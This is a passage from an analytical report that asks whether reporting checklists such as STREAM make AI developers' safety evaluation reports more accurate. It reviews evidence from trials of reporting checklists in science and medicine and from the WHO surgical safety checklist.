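Anthropic came closest to publishing a falsification condition. It published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain which combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. OpenAI's framework refers to "indicative thresholds", which the company uses internally. Reed and colleagues do not think falsification conditions have to be binding. They would accept a developer publishing an indicative set of results beforehand and then changing its mind for stated reasons, because readers could at least see the change.

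A small example from outside the leading AI companies shows how such an item can restrain a claim. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes a record of how a language model performs in a high-stakes setting, with minimum scores fixed before testing. The researchers filled in a card for their own system, which averaged 0.92, and admitted that they had not set any minimum scores in advance. They added that the system would have failed on two dimensions if the minimum had been 0.80 on each. The card records no release. This is one case, and people demonstrating their own framework have an unusually strong reason to answer its questions candidly.

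### Reports published since STREAM

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the three reports between April and June 2025, before McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August. The grades are therefore a baseline and cannot show whether STREAM changed anything.

Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the exercise on later reports. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so it is unclear whether developers now meet more of the criteria. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they did not measure this.

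Recent reports are long. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words, and the system cards averaged about 30,700 words each. The cards were hard to compare because some contained dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful, and developers used different settings even for the same benchmark. A 30,000-word card can also easily omit a sample question or a falsification condition, since each takes only a paragraph.

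Some cards also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) reports that it revised the GPT-6 Astra card on September 22 to add results from updated versions of some alignment evaluations, and again on September 29 to add an appendix on a new product. Anyone grading such a card would need to save a dated copy so that another grader could check the work.

Developers have started to endorse some checklist practices. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic now recommends validating automated graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting test settings so that others can reproduce the results. Rescoring Anthropic's own system cards could show whether they follow this advice.

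### Missing settings in published results

*Evaluation Cards* covers many more results than Reed and colleagues did, but in less depth. It is an online tool that combines published scores with information about the models, benchmarks and settings of each run. The researchers used it to examine about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

The tool traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark, is its accuracy on the advanced portion of a test called MATH-500. The score is accurate for that portion, but a reader who knows only the benchmark's name could take it as a score for the whole benchmark.

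The tool also checks for the settings needed to repeat a test, such as the prompt template and the maximum answer length. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the settings and the developers' records contained 0.0%.

Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These cases may not be typical, since people may be more likely to repeat a test if they doubt the result, but they are a reason for caution about the many scores that only a developer has reported. More independent results are becoming available. The startup Gray Swan now tests leading models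 on 17 benchmarks and says it controls its own findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

*Evaluation Cards* probably overstates how much developers conceal, because it takes its data on test runs from a shared repository that volunteers contribute to. A setting that a developer published in a system card could be missing from that repository. The figures also cover benchmarks of every kind, and the pattern for dangerous-capability evaluations may differ.

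The researchers object that checklists filled in by hand duplicate work and that few developers have adopted them, so their tool collects most of its information automatically. Because it can find only published information, it misses decisions such as commitments made before a test run, which seldom leave a public trace. Such a tool could check thousands of reports for confidence intervals, but it could not establish whether a developer chose its threshold before seeing the score.

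### Academic papers and VERSIO-AI

*Frontier Lag* examines claims as well as disclosures, but in academic papers rather than developers' reports. David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor used an AI model to identify 18,574 papers that tested named language models among 112,303 records. Most of the papers were published between 2022 and April 2026. They measured how far each paper's model lagged behind the best one available at the time of testing, and recorded which settings the paper disclosed and whether the abstract drew a conclusion about "AI" in general.

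The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The lag is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a known date and a suitable model, the median lag was 3.52 points.

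Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to the model they tested, though the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Of the papers that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on.

More than half of the abstracts generalised from particular models to AI as a class, and the odds of doing so rose by about 23% a year. This kind of overclaiming can be falsely reassuring. If researchers test a weak model without tools and conclude that "AI cannot do this", readers may wrongly assume that the best models can't either. Gringras and Salahshoor's main analysis did not support their expectation that papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20.

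The auditors propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers details such as the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode and available tools. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it. Version 1.2 is still a draft open to comment. They proposed it in response to the papers they had audited, so the audit doesn't show whether the checklist works.

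A smaller audit they cite suggests which items authors would find easiest to meet. Ko and colleagues checked 159 papers on medical uses of language models, all from leading journals, against the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist. Of these papers, 96.9% reported the model's version and 49.1% gave the exact prompt, but only 6.3% addressed whether the model had web access. If a journal weighted all items equally, a paper could score well while omitting the setting most likely to explain its result.

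### Indexes of AI companies

Two regular indexes grade whole companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including their training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes this as a decline in the industry's openness.

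The two averages are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power, and a developer could raise its score by disclosing more about either without improving the argument for any safety claim.

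The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more directly. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. The six indicators for risk assessment include how openly companies disclose their elicitation methods and whether outsiders review their evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment. Meta received a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four an F.

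These grades combine indicators that matter to a safety claim with others that don't. A company could earn credit in risk assessment for paying people who find security flaws, even if its model report contained no falsification condition. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't separate the effect of elicitation from the rest. The overall grade is even less useful for this purpose. OpenAI's fell from C+ to C in the same edition where it took the lead on risk assessment.

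The institute relies mainly on public information and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims or easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. A low grade may therefore mean that a company tested its model badly or that it tested well but disclosed little.

The audits and indexes compare as follows.

| Source | What the researchers examined | What they measured | What remains unknown |
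|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | Three model reports from 2025 | Disclosure of STREAM's items | Whether later reports do better |
| *Evaluation Cards* | About 102,000 test results | Recorded settings, and agreement between sources | Whether the conclusions drawn from the scores are justified |
| *Frontier Lag* | 18,574 academic papers | Lag behind the best models, disclosed settings, breadth of conclusions | How often developers overgeneralise |
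| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 13 companies | Disclosure on 100 indicators | Whether safety claims are well supported |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies | Expert grades for safety practices | Whether a low grade reflects bad practice or silence |

Only *Frontier Lag* measured how broad conclusions were across a large sample, and none of the five papers compared documents written with a checklist to similar documents written without one.

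### How to test whether a checklist changes claims

A useful study would examine a report's conclusions as well as its disclosures, since a developer can disclose more and still overclaim. Reviewers would list the safety claims in each report and judge whether each one goes further than the reported evidence. At least two reviewers should judge each claim independently, without knowing whether the developer had used a checklist, and the study should report how often they agreed.

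A checklist could reduce overclaiming by leading a developer either to weaken a claim or to publish evidence it already had that justifies the claim. The study should count these two outcomes separately. It should also count the well-supported claims that developers drop or weaken, because a developer could eliminate overclaims by removing every conclusion from its report.

Comparing reports from before and after August 2025 would be a start, but claims change for many reasons. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A reader who compared reports only by date could wrongly attribute this more cautious claim to a checklist.

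STREAM's narrow scope offers a partial solution. It covers biology but not cybersecurity, and many model reports have sections on both, so the cybersecurity sections can show roughly what would have happened without STREAM. If the share of overclaimed conclusions fell from 50% to 35% in the biology sections and from 50% to 45% in the cybersecurity sections of the same reports, the estimated effect of STREAM would be 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. This estimate would be too low if developers had also applied STREAM's lessons to cybersecurity, and too high if biology had come under more pressure from regulators or critics than cybersecurity.

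Random assignment would give a clearer answer, as it has for checklists in other fields. Researchers could ask developers to submit draft reports and randomly choose half the drafts for a checklist review before publication. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overclaiming from 50% to 35% at the 5% significance level, they would need about 340 claims in total, if the claims were independent.

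However, claims in the same report tend to share faults because the same people write them. With 15 claims per report and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the required number of claims grows by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, to about 1,290 from 86 reports. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 cards, so a trial of this size would probably take years and need the cooperation of almost every major developer.

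A quicker experiment could give several hundred experienced evaluators the same test results, such as OpenAI's scores for o3, and ask each to write a conclusion. A random half would also receive the checklist. The conclusions would be independent, so about 340 participants would be enough to detect an effect of the same size. None of them would have a model to release, so the experiment could show whether a checklist prevents honest mistakes, but not whether it restrains a company that wants a particular conclusion.

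## What trials of reporting checklists in science have found

Medical journals have used reporting checklists for research papers since the 1990s, and researchers have tested some of them in randomised trials. Most of the studies measured whether a paper disclosed a particular fact. A checklist for safety claims also has to affect the conclusions, which is harder.

### Machine learning papers

In 2019, the AI conference NeurIPS began requiring a reproducibility checklist with every submission. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether the paper clearly described its model and defined its error bars. The conference also began to expect, but not require, code with accepted papers, and invited volunteers to try to reproduce published results.

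*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of final papers that included code rose from less than 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The checklist may have contributed, but so may the new code policy. ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in 2019 after telling authors that it would consider code availability in its decisions.

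The programme also made a rare comparison of authors' claims with what reviewers saw. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their initial submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) reports that 38.8% of all submissions claimed to provide code and reviewers confirmed it for 27.7%. Anyone who relied on the authors' answers would have overestimated the availability of code by about 40%.

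Some of the unconfirmed claims may have been honest. Pineau and colleagues counted a claim as confirmed if at least one reviewer reported seeing the code, and reviewers can miss an attachment. Some authors may also have meant they would release their code later, as Magnusson and colleagues found in comments on a similar checklist.

Other answers were hard to reconcile. For 87% of the NeurIPS submissions, authors said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics, but for 36% they said error bars did not apply. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of the 36% must have contained experiments.

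When the conference asked reviewers whether the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a paper, 34% said yes. These reviewers also gave higher scores, but that may be because good papers had better answers. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

### Ten thousand completed checklists

Magnusson and colleagues studied a larger set of answers, from four conferences on natural language processing (NLP) in 2020 and 2021. They had 10,405 completed checklists after removing withdrawn papers and those that editors had rejected without review. Each conference's version had 17 or 18 items on models, experiments and data. Authors had to complete the checklist, but they could answer "no" to any item and still submit their paper.

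Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped papers by their number of "yes" answers, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53). Careful researchers probably both report more and do better work, so the correlation is not evidence that the checklist improved the papers.

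The pattern did not hold for the 664 papers with "yes" on every item. Their acceptance rates were 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below the overall rate, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked every box to get past the form. Reviewers apparently judged these papers on their contents rather than their checklists.

Magnusson and colleagues compared the answers for accepted papers with an earlier manual check of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, to see whether reporting had improved. Eight of ten items were more common afterwards. However, the later figures were authors' own claims rather than the results of a manual check. If authors overstated every item as much as NeurIPS authors overstated code, an item that was present in 50% of papers throughout would appear to rise to 70% (0.50 ÷ 0.714). The manual check was also small, so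 the figure for an item found in half of the 50 papers has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports probably overestimate the true rates, and they describe the increase only as possible. They also found little change between the four conferences, which suggests that any early improvement had stalled. At the two conferences that asked reviewers how useful the checklist was, 17.0% found it very useful and 59.9% somewhat useful.

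None of the items concerned the paper's conclusions, so an author could truthfully answer "yes" to all of them and still claim far more than the experiments showed.

### A randomised trial at PLOS ONE

The best test of a checklist on its own comes from animal research. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report, and many journals endorse them. The IICARus trial (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019, *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*) randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE to two groups. For 845 manuscripts, the journal asked authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page where they had addressed each item. The other 844 went through the normal process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment.

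The journal told authors that their paper could not advance without the checklist, but let it advance anyway if they ignored a second request. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

PLOS ONE accepted 340 papers from the control group and 332 from the checklist group, 672 in total (the abstract wrongly gives 762). Trained assessors scored each paper on 38 subitems without knowing which group it was in. No paper met all of them. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group.

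Only one subitem clearly improved. The share of papers with adequate details of the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Authors can easily add these details when they submit a paper, and doing so rarely makes a study look weak. Reporting of blinding (whether the people measuring the results knew which animals had received the treatment) barely changed, from 18.8% to 19.2%. That may be because admitting a lack of blinding gives reviewers a reason to doubt the findings.

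The trial could have missed modest improvements. Hair and colleagues planned for enough papers to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in a single subitem, and they corrected for testing many subitems at once. In an exploratory analysis, the share of papers that stated whether animals were randomly assigned rose from 29.1% to 41.5%. Taken alone, this 12-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 20 points, but it was one of many comparisons.

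Full compliance was also an unusually demanding goal. A paper with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 38 subitems would have only a 2% chance of meeting them all (0.9³⁸). The median score is therefore a fairer measure of the ARRIVE checklist, and it rose by less than three percentage points. STREAM has the same problem because it also requires full marks, and with the same odds on each of its 23 criteria, about 9% of reports would pass.

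The request also had a cost. The median time that accepted papers spent in the editorial office rose from six days to nine.

*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues, 2023) examined 250 papers from 2018 with at least one author at a Danish university and found a similar gap between stated and actual compliance. Eighteen papers claimed to comply with ARRIVE, and none came close to full compliance. Only three included a checklist, and the checklist entries did not always match the paper.

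### The Nature journals' mandatory checklist

In May 2013, the Nature journals started requiring authors of life-science papers to complete a checklist when they revised their manuscripts. The authors had to indicate where the paper addressed each point. The checklist had ten items, and four topics were especially important for judging whether bias could explain a result:

- whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random
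- whether the people assessing the outcomes were blinded
- how the researchers chose the sample size
- whether they excluded any animals from the analysis.

*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares Nature papers submitted before and after the change with papers on similar topics in other journals. Two trained assessors scored each paper with journal names and dates removed. Among Nature papers on live animals, the share that covered all four topics, where relevant, rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16.4%). In the other journals, the share was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after, so a general improvement across the field cannot explain the difference.

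The results for the same four topics differ sharply from those at PLOS ONE. The Nature figures in the following table count all papers that discussed a measure, including those that reported not taking it.

| Topic | PLOS ONE, no request | PLOS ONE, checklist requested | Nature, before | Nature, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 29% | 42% | 10% | 68% |
| Blinding | 19% | 19% | 6% | 63% |
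| Sample size | 4% | 8% | 4% | 64% |
| Exclusions | 13% | 14% | 14% | 31% |
| All four | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 16.4% |

The two studies defined some items differently, so small differences between journals mean little. The sample-size row for PLOS ONE, for example, includes only papers that reported a calculation. But the Nature journals gained more than 55 points on three topics, which is too much for definitions alone to explain.

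Much of the increase came from authors admitting that they had not taken a precaution. After the change, 42 of 184 Nature papers reported blinding, up from 8 of 198. Another 73 met the requirement with a statement about blinding but did not report using it. Twenty-seven papers reported a sample size calculation, and 90 only mentioned sample size.

Such admissions let readers take the missing precaution into account, but they do not mean that the experiments were better. Authors received the checklist during revision, when they had usually finished most of their experiments. Even the rise in reported blinding may therefore be partly a change in reporting, because some earlier authors may have used blinding without mentioning it. The researchers did not measure whether authors who admitted a weakness also softened their conclusions.

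There are other reasons for caution. The journals were not randomly assigned to adopt the checklist. The publisher employed the person who selected the Nature papers, though that person followed a set procedure. Assessors' agreement on individual questions ranged from 98% to no better than chance. Reporting improved much less for experiments on cells and tissues outside the body, and only 3.3% of those papers covered all four topics after the change.

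Two other comparisons favour Nature. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* uses software to score how many criteria for rigorous research each paper addresses. Nature's average score rose by nearly two points over a few years, starting with its campaign in 2013 and 2014. The average at PNAS, which had published reports calling for more rigour, rose from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compares Nature with the journal Cell and links the checklist to better reporting.

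These two sources differ on whether more Nature papers began stating the animals' sex. In the software's scores, an increase in such papers accounts for part of Nature's improvement, but the comparison with Cell found no significant change between 2013 and 2015. The result for Nature was close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06), so the comparison may have missed a real increase.

### CONSORT and clinical trials

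CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reporting randomised clinical trials. Hundreds of medical journals endorse it. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations of its effect, covering 16,604 trials. Reporting was more complete on 25 of 27 measures in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that did not. The difference was statistically significant on five, using a strict 1% threshold.

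One of the larger differences was in reporting of allocation concealment, which keeps the people enrolling patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Papers in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately as papers in other journals (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of papers in other journals described it adequately, this ratio would imply about 54% in endorsing journals.

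None of the 50 evaluations used random assignment, and better journals may be more likely both to endorse CONSORT and to attract careful authors. "Endorsement" could mean anything from a supportive editorial to a required checklist, and Turner and colleagues could not find out which journals enforced the checklist. Three of the five reviewers led the group that maintains CONSORT and so had a stake in the result, though they criticised the quality of the evidence. *Avoidable waste related to inadequate methods and incomplete reporting of interventions* reports a smaller, less favourable comparison of 121 trials in sub-Saharan Africa. Authors fully described the treatment in 62% of trials in journals that required CONSORT and 51% in other journals, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

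In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) report a disappointing result from a randomised trial of a CONSORT tool. They recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require authors to submit a completed checklist. Authors revising their papers visited a website that randomly gave them either a checklist tailored to their type of trial or only a tool for drawing a diagram of how patients moved through the trial. The researchers then checked the revised papers for the items they considered most important and most often missing.

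Papers in the checklist group included 51% of these items, compared with 47% in the control group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 10 percentage points, which excludes the 15-point improvement that Hopewell and colleagues had hoped for. They had to drop 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mostly because these did not report randomised trials. In more than a fifth of the remaining papers, the authors had misidentified which additional CONSORT items applied to their trial, which limits how much a tailored checklist can help.

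*CONSORT 2025 statement*, the latest version, describes the reporting of randomised trials as still inadequate, almost three decades after the first one.

### Switched outcomes

Failures to follow CONSORT can affect what a trial appears to show. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as survival after one year. If they later replace or omit some, they can choose the results that look best. If a treatment has no effect and researchers measure 12 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look like a success (1 − 0.95¹²).

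In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers. CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial has started, as long as they disclose and explain the change in the paper.

Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. When NEJM and JAMA editors attributed missing outcomes to a lack of space, Goldacre and colleagues pointed to these additions.

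Goldacre and colleagues sent the journal a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%). NEJM and JAMA rejected every letter, while The Lancet published 80% of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days. NEJM told the team it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. It also said interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that had taken Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial.

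Editors at Annals of Internal Medicine objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices, and that the discrepancies in the papers they examined did not change the interpretation of the trials. Their objection has some merit for the 58 trials, since omitting a minor secondary outcome counted as a discrepancy. But a poorly chosen outcome does not justify hiding a change that CONSORT would have allowed researchers to disclose.

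COMPare did not measure how often switched outcomes led to exaggerated conclusions. An earlier systematic review that Goldacre and colleagues cite included eight studies of how switching affected statistical significance. In those studies, switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials. This is evidence that poor disclosure can make results look stronger, but it does not show that a checklist prevents this.

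### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the research question and methods before the researchers collect data. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then have less reason to change the outcomes, and reviewers can still correct a flawed design.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports in psychology and in 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Unlike most checklist studies, it measured a difference in papers' conclusions.

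The comparison was not randomised, and many of the registered reports repeated earlier experiments, which may have had a lower chance of success. Researchers may also choose registered reports when they are unsure of the answer. Even so, 96% is implausibly high for research with uncertain outcomes, so selective publication or analysis probably explains part of the gap.

Unlike most psychologists, AI developers often have an incentive to find a negative result, namely that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the same pressures apply, they will probably reach too many reassuring conclusions.

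### Which checklists had larger effects

The main studies of reporting differ in several ways at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of any one feature.

| Checklist | Comparison | When authors completed it | Whether anyone checked the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP conferences | Before and after | At submission | Reviewers could see them | Eight of ten items apparently more common, based on self-reports |
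| ARRIVE at PLOS ONE | Randomised | At submission | No | One of 38 subitems clearly improved |
| WebCONSORT | Randomised | At revision | Unknown | 51% of items reported, compared with 47% |
| Nature journals | Before and after, with matched journals | At revision | Editors were heavily involved | All four main topics covered in 16.4% of animal papers, up from 0% |
| CONSORT endorsement | Endorsing and other journals | Varied | Varied or unknown | 25 of 27 measures better, five significantly |

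Checking by editors is the most plausible reason Nature did better than PLOS ONE. Hair and colleagues suggest this, and cite an earlier randomised trial by Cobo and colleagues as evidence that checking papers against reporting guidelines during peer review improves them. Kousholt and colleagues make a similar argument from the Danish papers. Of the 2018 papers, 96.8% stated that they complied with the law on animal experiments, a statement journals routinely demand, but only 18.4% said anything about reducing, refining or replacing the use of animals.

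But Nature is also a more prestigious journal, so its authors have more to gain from satisfying an editor, and they probably have more staff to help them do it. A fair test would use papers from a single journal and randomly choose which ones have their checklists verified.

The evidence on timing is mixed. Nature and WebCONSORT both gave authors a checklist at revision, with very different results, so timing alone does not explain Nature's success. Hair and colleagues suggest that even submission may be too late. By then, an author can add a missing fact but cannot blind the people who measured the outcomes. Registered reports avoid this problem because reviewers see the plan while the researchers can still change it.

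Hair and colleagues also recommend shorter checklists that focus on the most important items. This seems sensible, since an editor can verify four answers more easily than 38, and assessors often disagreed about how to score the more obscure items. But no study here compared a short checklist with a long one in a randomized trial. Nature's checklist was shorter than ARRIVE, but it also had more support from editors.

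### Safety reports without an editor

An AI company publishes its own model reports, so no editor can hold one back until the company adds a missing baseline or explains how it chose a threshold. A company that adopts STREAM voluntarily and grades itself would be in much the same position as authors at PLOS ONE, where the checklist had little effect. It might have even less reason to answer carefully, because those authors needed the journal to accept their papers.

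Publishing the completed checklist would help somewhat. Magnusson and colleagues recommend this for NLP papers, with each answer citing the section that supports it so that readers can find the evidence. PLOS ONE authors also had to provide page numbers, but nobody used them to verify the answers. For a safety report, someone outside the company would have to check the answers and record which ones they confirmed. Until then, readers should treat a company's "yes" as an unverified claim, much like the NeurIPS authors' claims about code.

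To act more like Nature's editors, an outside reviewer would need to see a draft before publication and be able to require changes to its wording. Goldacre and colleagues sent journals detailed evidence of discrepancies, but only after the papers had appeared, and they could not make the journals respond. Outside reviewers under Anthropic's current policy are in a similar position, because they normally see a Risk Report after the chief executive has approved it.

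A reviewer cannot confirm some answers from the published text, such as whether the developer chose its rule-out condition before seeing the score. A developer could solve this by giving a dated copy of its tests, thresholds and planned elicitation to an AI institute before testing begins. COMPare suggests that this would work only if someone later compared the copy with the published report. If each test took as long to check as a clinical trial did in COMPare, checking a report with 12 tests would take 12 to 84 hours.

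An arrangement closer to a registered report would go further by having the outside reviewer approve the plan, including the conclusion that each range of scores would justify, before the developer ran the tests. Before OpenAI tested o3, for example, a reviewer could have asked why scores below the experts' consensus would show that the model could not meaningfully help a novice. The developer could still change the plan if it found a better way to elicit the model's abilities, but it would have to disclose the change and explain how it affected the conclusion.

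## Whether checklists prevent incidents

A checklist for safety reports can prevent an incident only if it makes a claim more accurate, the more accurate claim changes a decision, and the changed decision averts harm. The trials of reporting checklists in science provide evidence only about the first step.

A checklist can prevent an incident only if it corrects an overclaim, the correction changes the developer's decision, and the new decision averts the incident. Suppose a checklist corrects 30% of overclaims, a corrected claim changes the decision 20% of the time, and a changed decision averts half of the incidents that would have followed. The checklist would then prevent 3% of the incidents that result from overclaiming (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, because nobody appears to have measured any of the three for AI. Developers do sometimes act on test results, as OpenAI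 did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but more careful wording in a system card won't prevent incidents if the company has already decided to release the model.

A conduct checklist can prevent incidents directly. For example, requiring testers to confirm before a run that a model cannot reach the internet may prevent an accident, regardless of what the developer later publishes. The best-studied checklist of this kind comes from surgery.

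### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments at the end.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in complications, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points.

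But the study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes during the study could have contributed to the improvement. Staff may also have worked more carefully because researchers were recording the results. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that results improved even though staff did not fully follow the checklist, and describes a debate about whether the checklist or a change in hospital culture caused the improvement.

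Many hospitals adopted the checklist after these results. Ontario introduced a policy to get all its hospitals to use one, which Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) treated as a natural experiment. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, they compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist.

| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
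|---|---|---|
| How the checklist arrived | Through a research programme | Through provincial policy |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11% and 7% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Source of the data | Collected for the study | Administrative health records |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% intervals run from about 20% fewer deaths to 3% more, and from about 10% fewer complications to 3% more. These results rule out an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by almost half, but not a smaller benefit. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify a short conversation before each operation.

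One explanation for the difference is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. In an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the near-perfect compliance that hospitals reported. A related explanation, which Urbach suggested in HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, is that hospitals may become more safety-conscious when they develop a checklist themselves, while a mandate may not have the same result.

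Poor use probably explains only part of the gap between the two studies. The first study found 36% fewer complications, while the most favourable end of the Ontario interval is a reduction of about 10%. For poor use alone to explain the gap, Ontario's hospitals would have had to get less than 28% of the original benefit (10 ÷ 36), even though teams in the first study did not follow the checklist fully either. The first study may also have overstated the effect, Ontario's hospitals may already have been doing most of what was on the list, or administrative records may have missed many complications.

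Later studies have not settled whether checklists prevent incidents. The review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covered 25 studies, of which two were randomised trials and only four had a control group observed at the same time. Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them and rose significantly in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 studies and rose in one. None of the studies in developed countries found a significant fall in deaths, compared with 75% of those in developing countries, but that 75% represents at most four studies. Many hospitals introduced teamwork training along with the checklist, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

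A more recent review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, rated the risk of bias as unclear in many studies because they left out details of randomisation and blinding. Reporting checklists such as CONSORT are supposed to elicit such details.

### Recorded and observed completion

Video recordings give some support to Leape's doubts. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot* compared recordings of 45 planned gynaecological operations in one operating room in 2021 with the patients' electronic records. Teams completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but 47% according to the recordings. The records overstated completion by almost 90%, a much larger error than in NeurIPS authors' statements about code.

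Measured compliance also depends on what researchers count. In the same 45 operations, every team carried out the first two stages of the checklist and 80% carried out the last, but teams skipped more than half of the items. A study that recorded only whether each stage took place would have made compliance look excellent. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) used this measure for the three stages in 12 hospitals, and its data were also self-reported.

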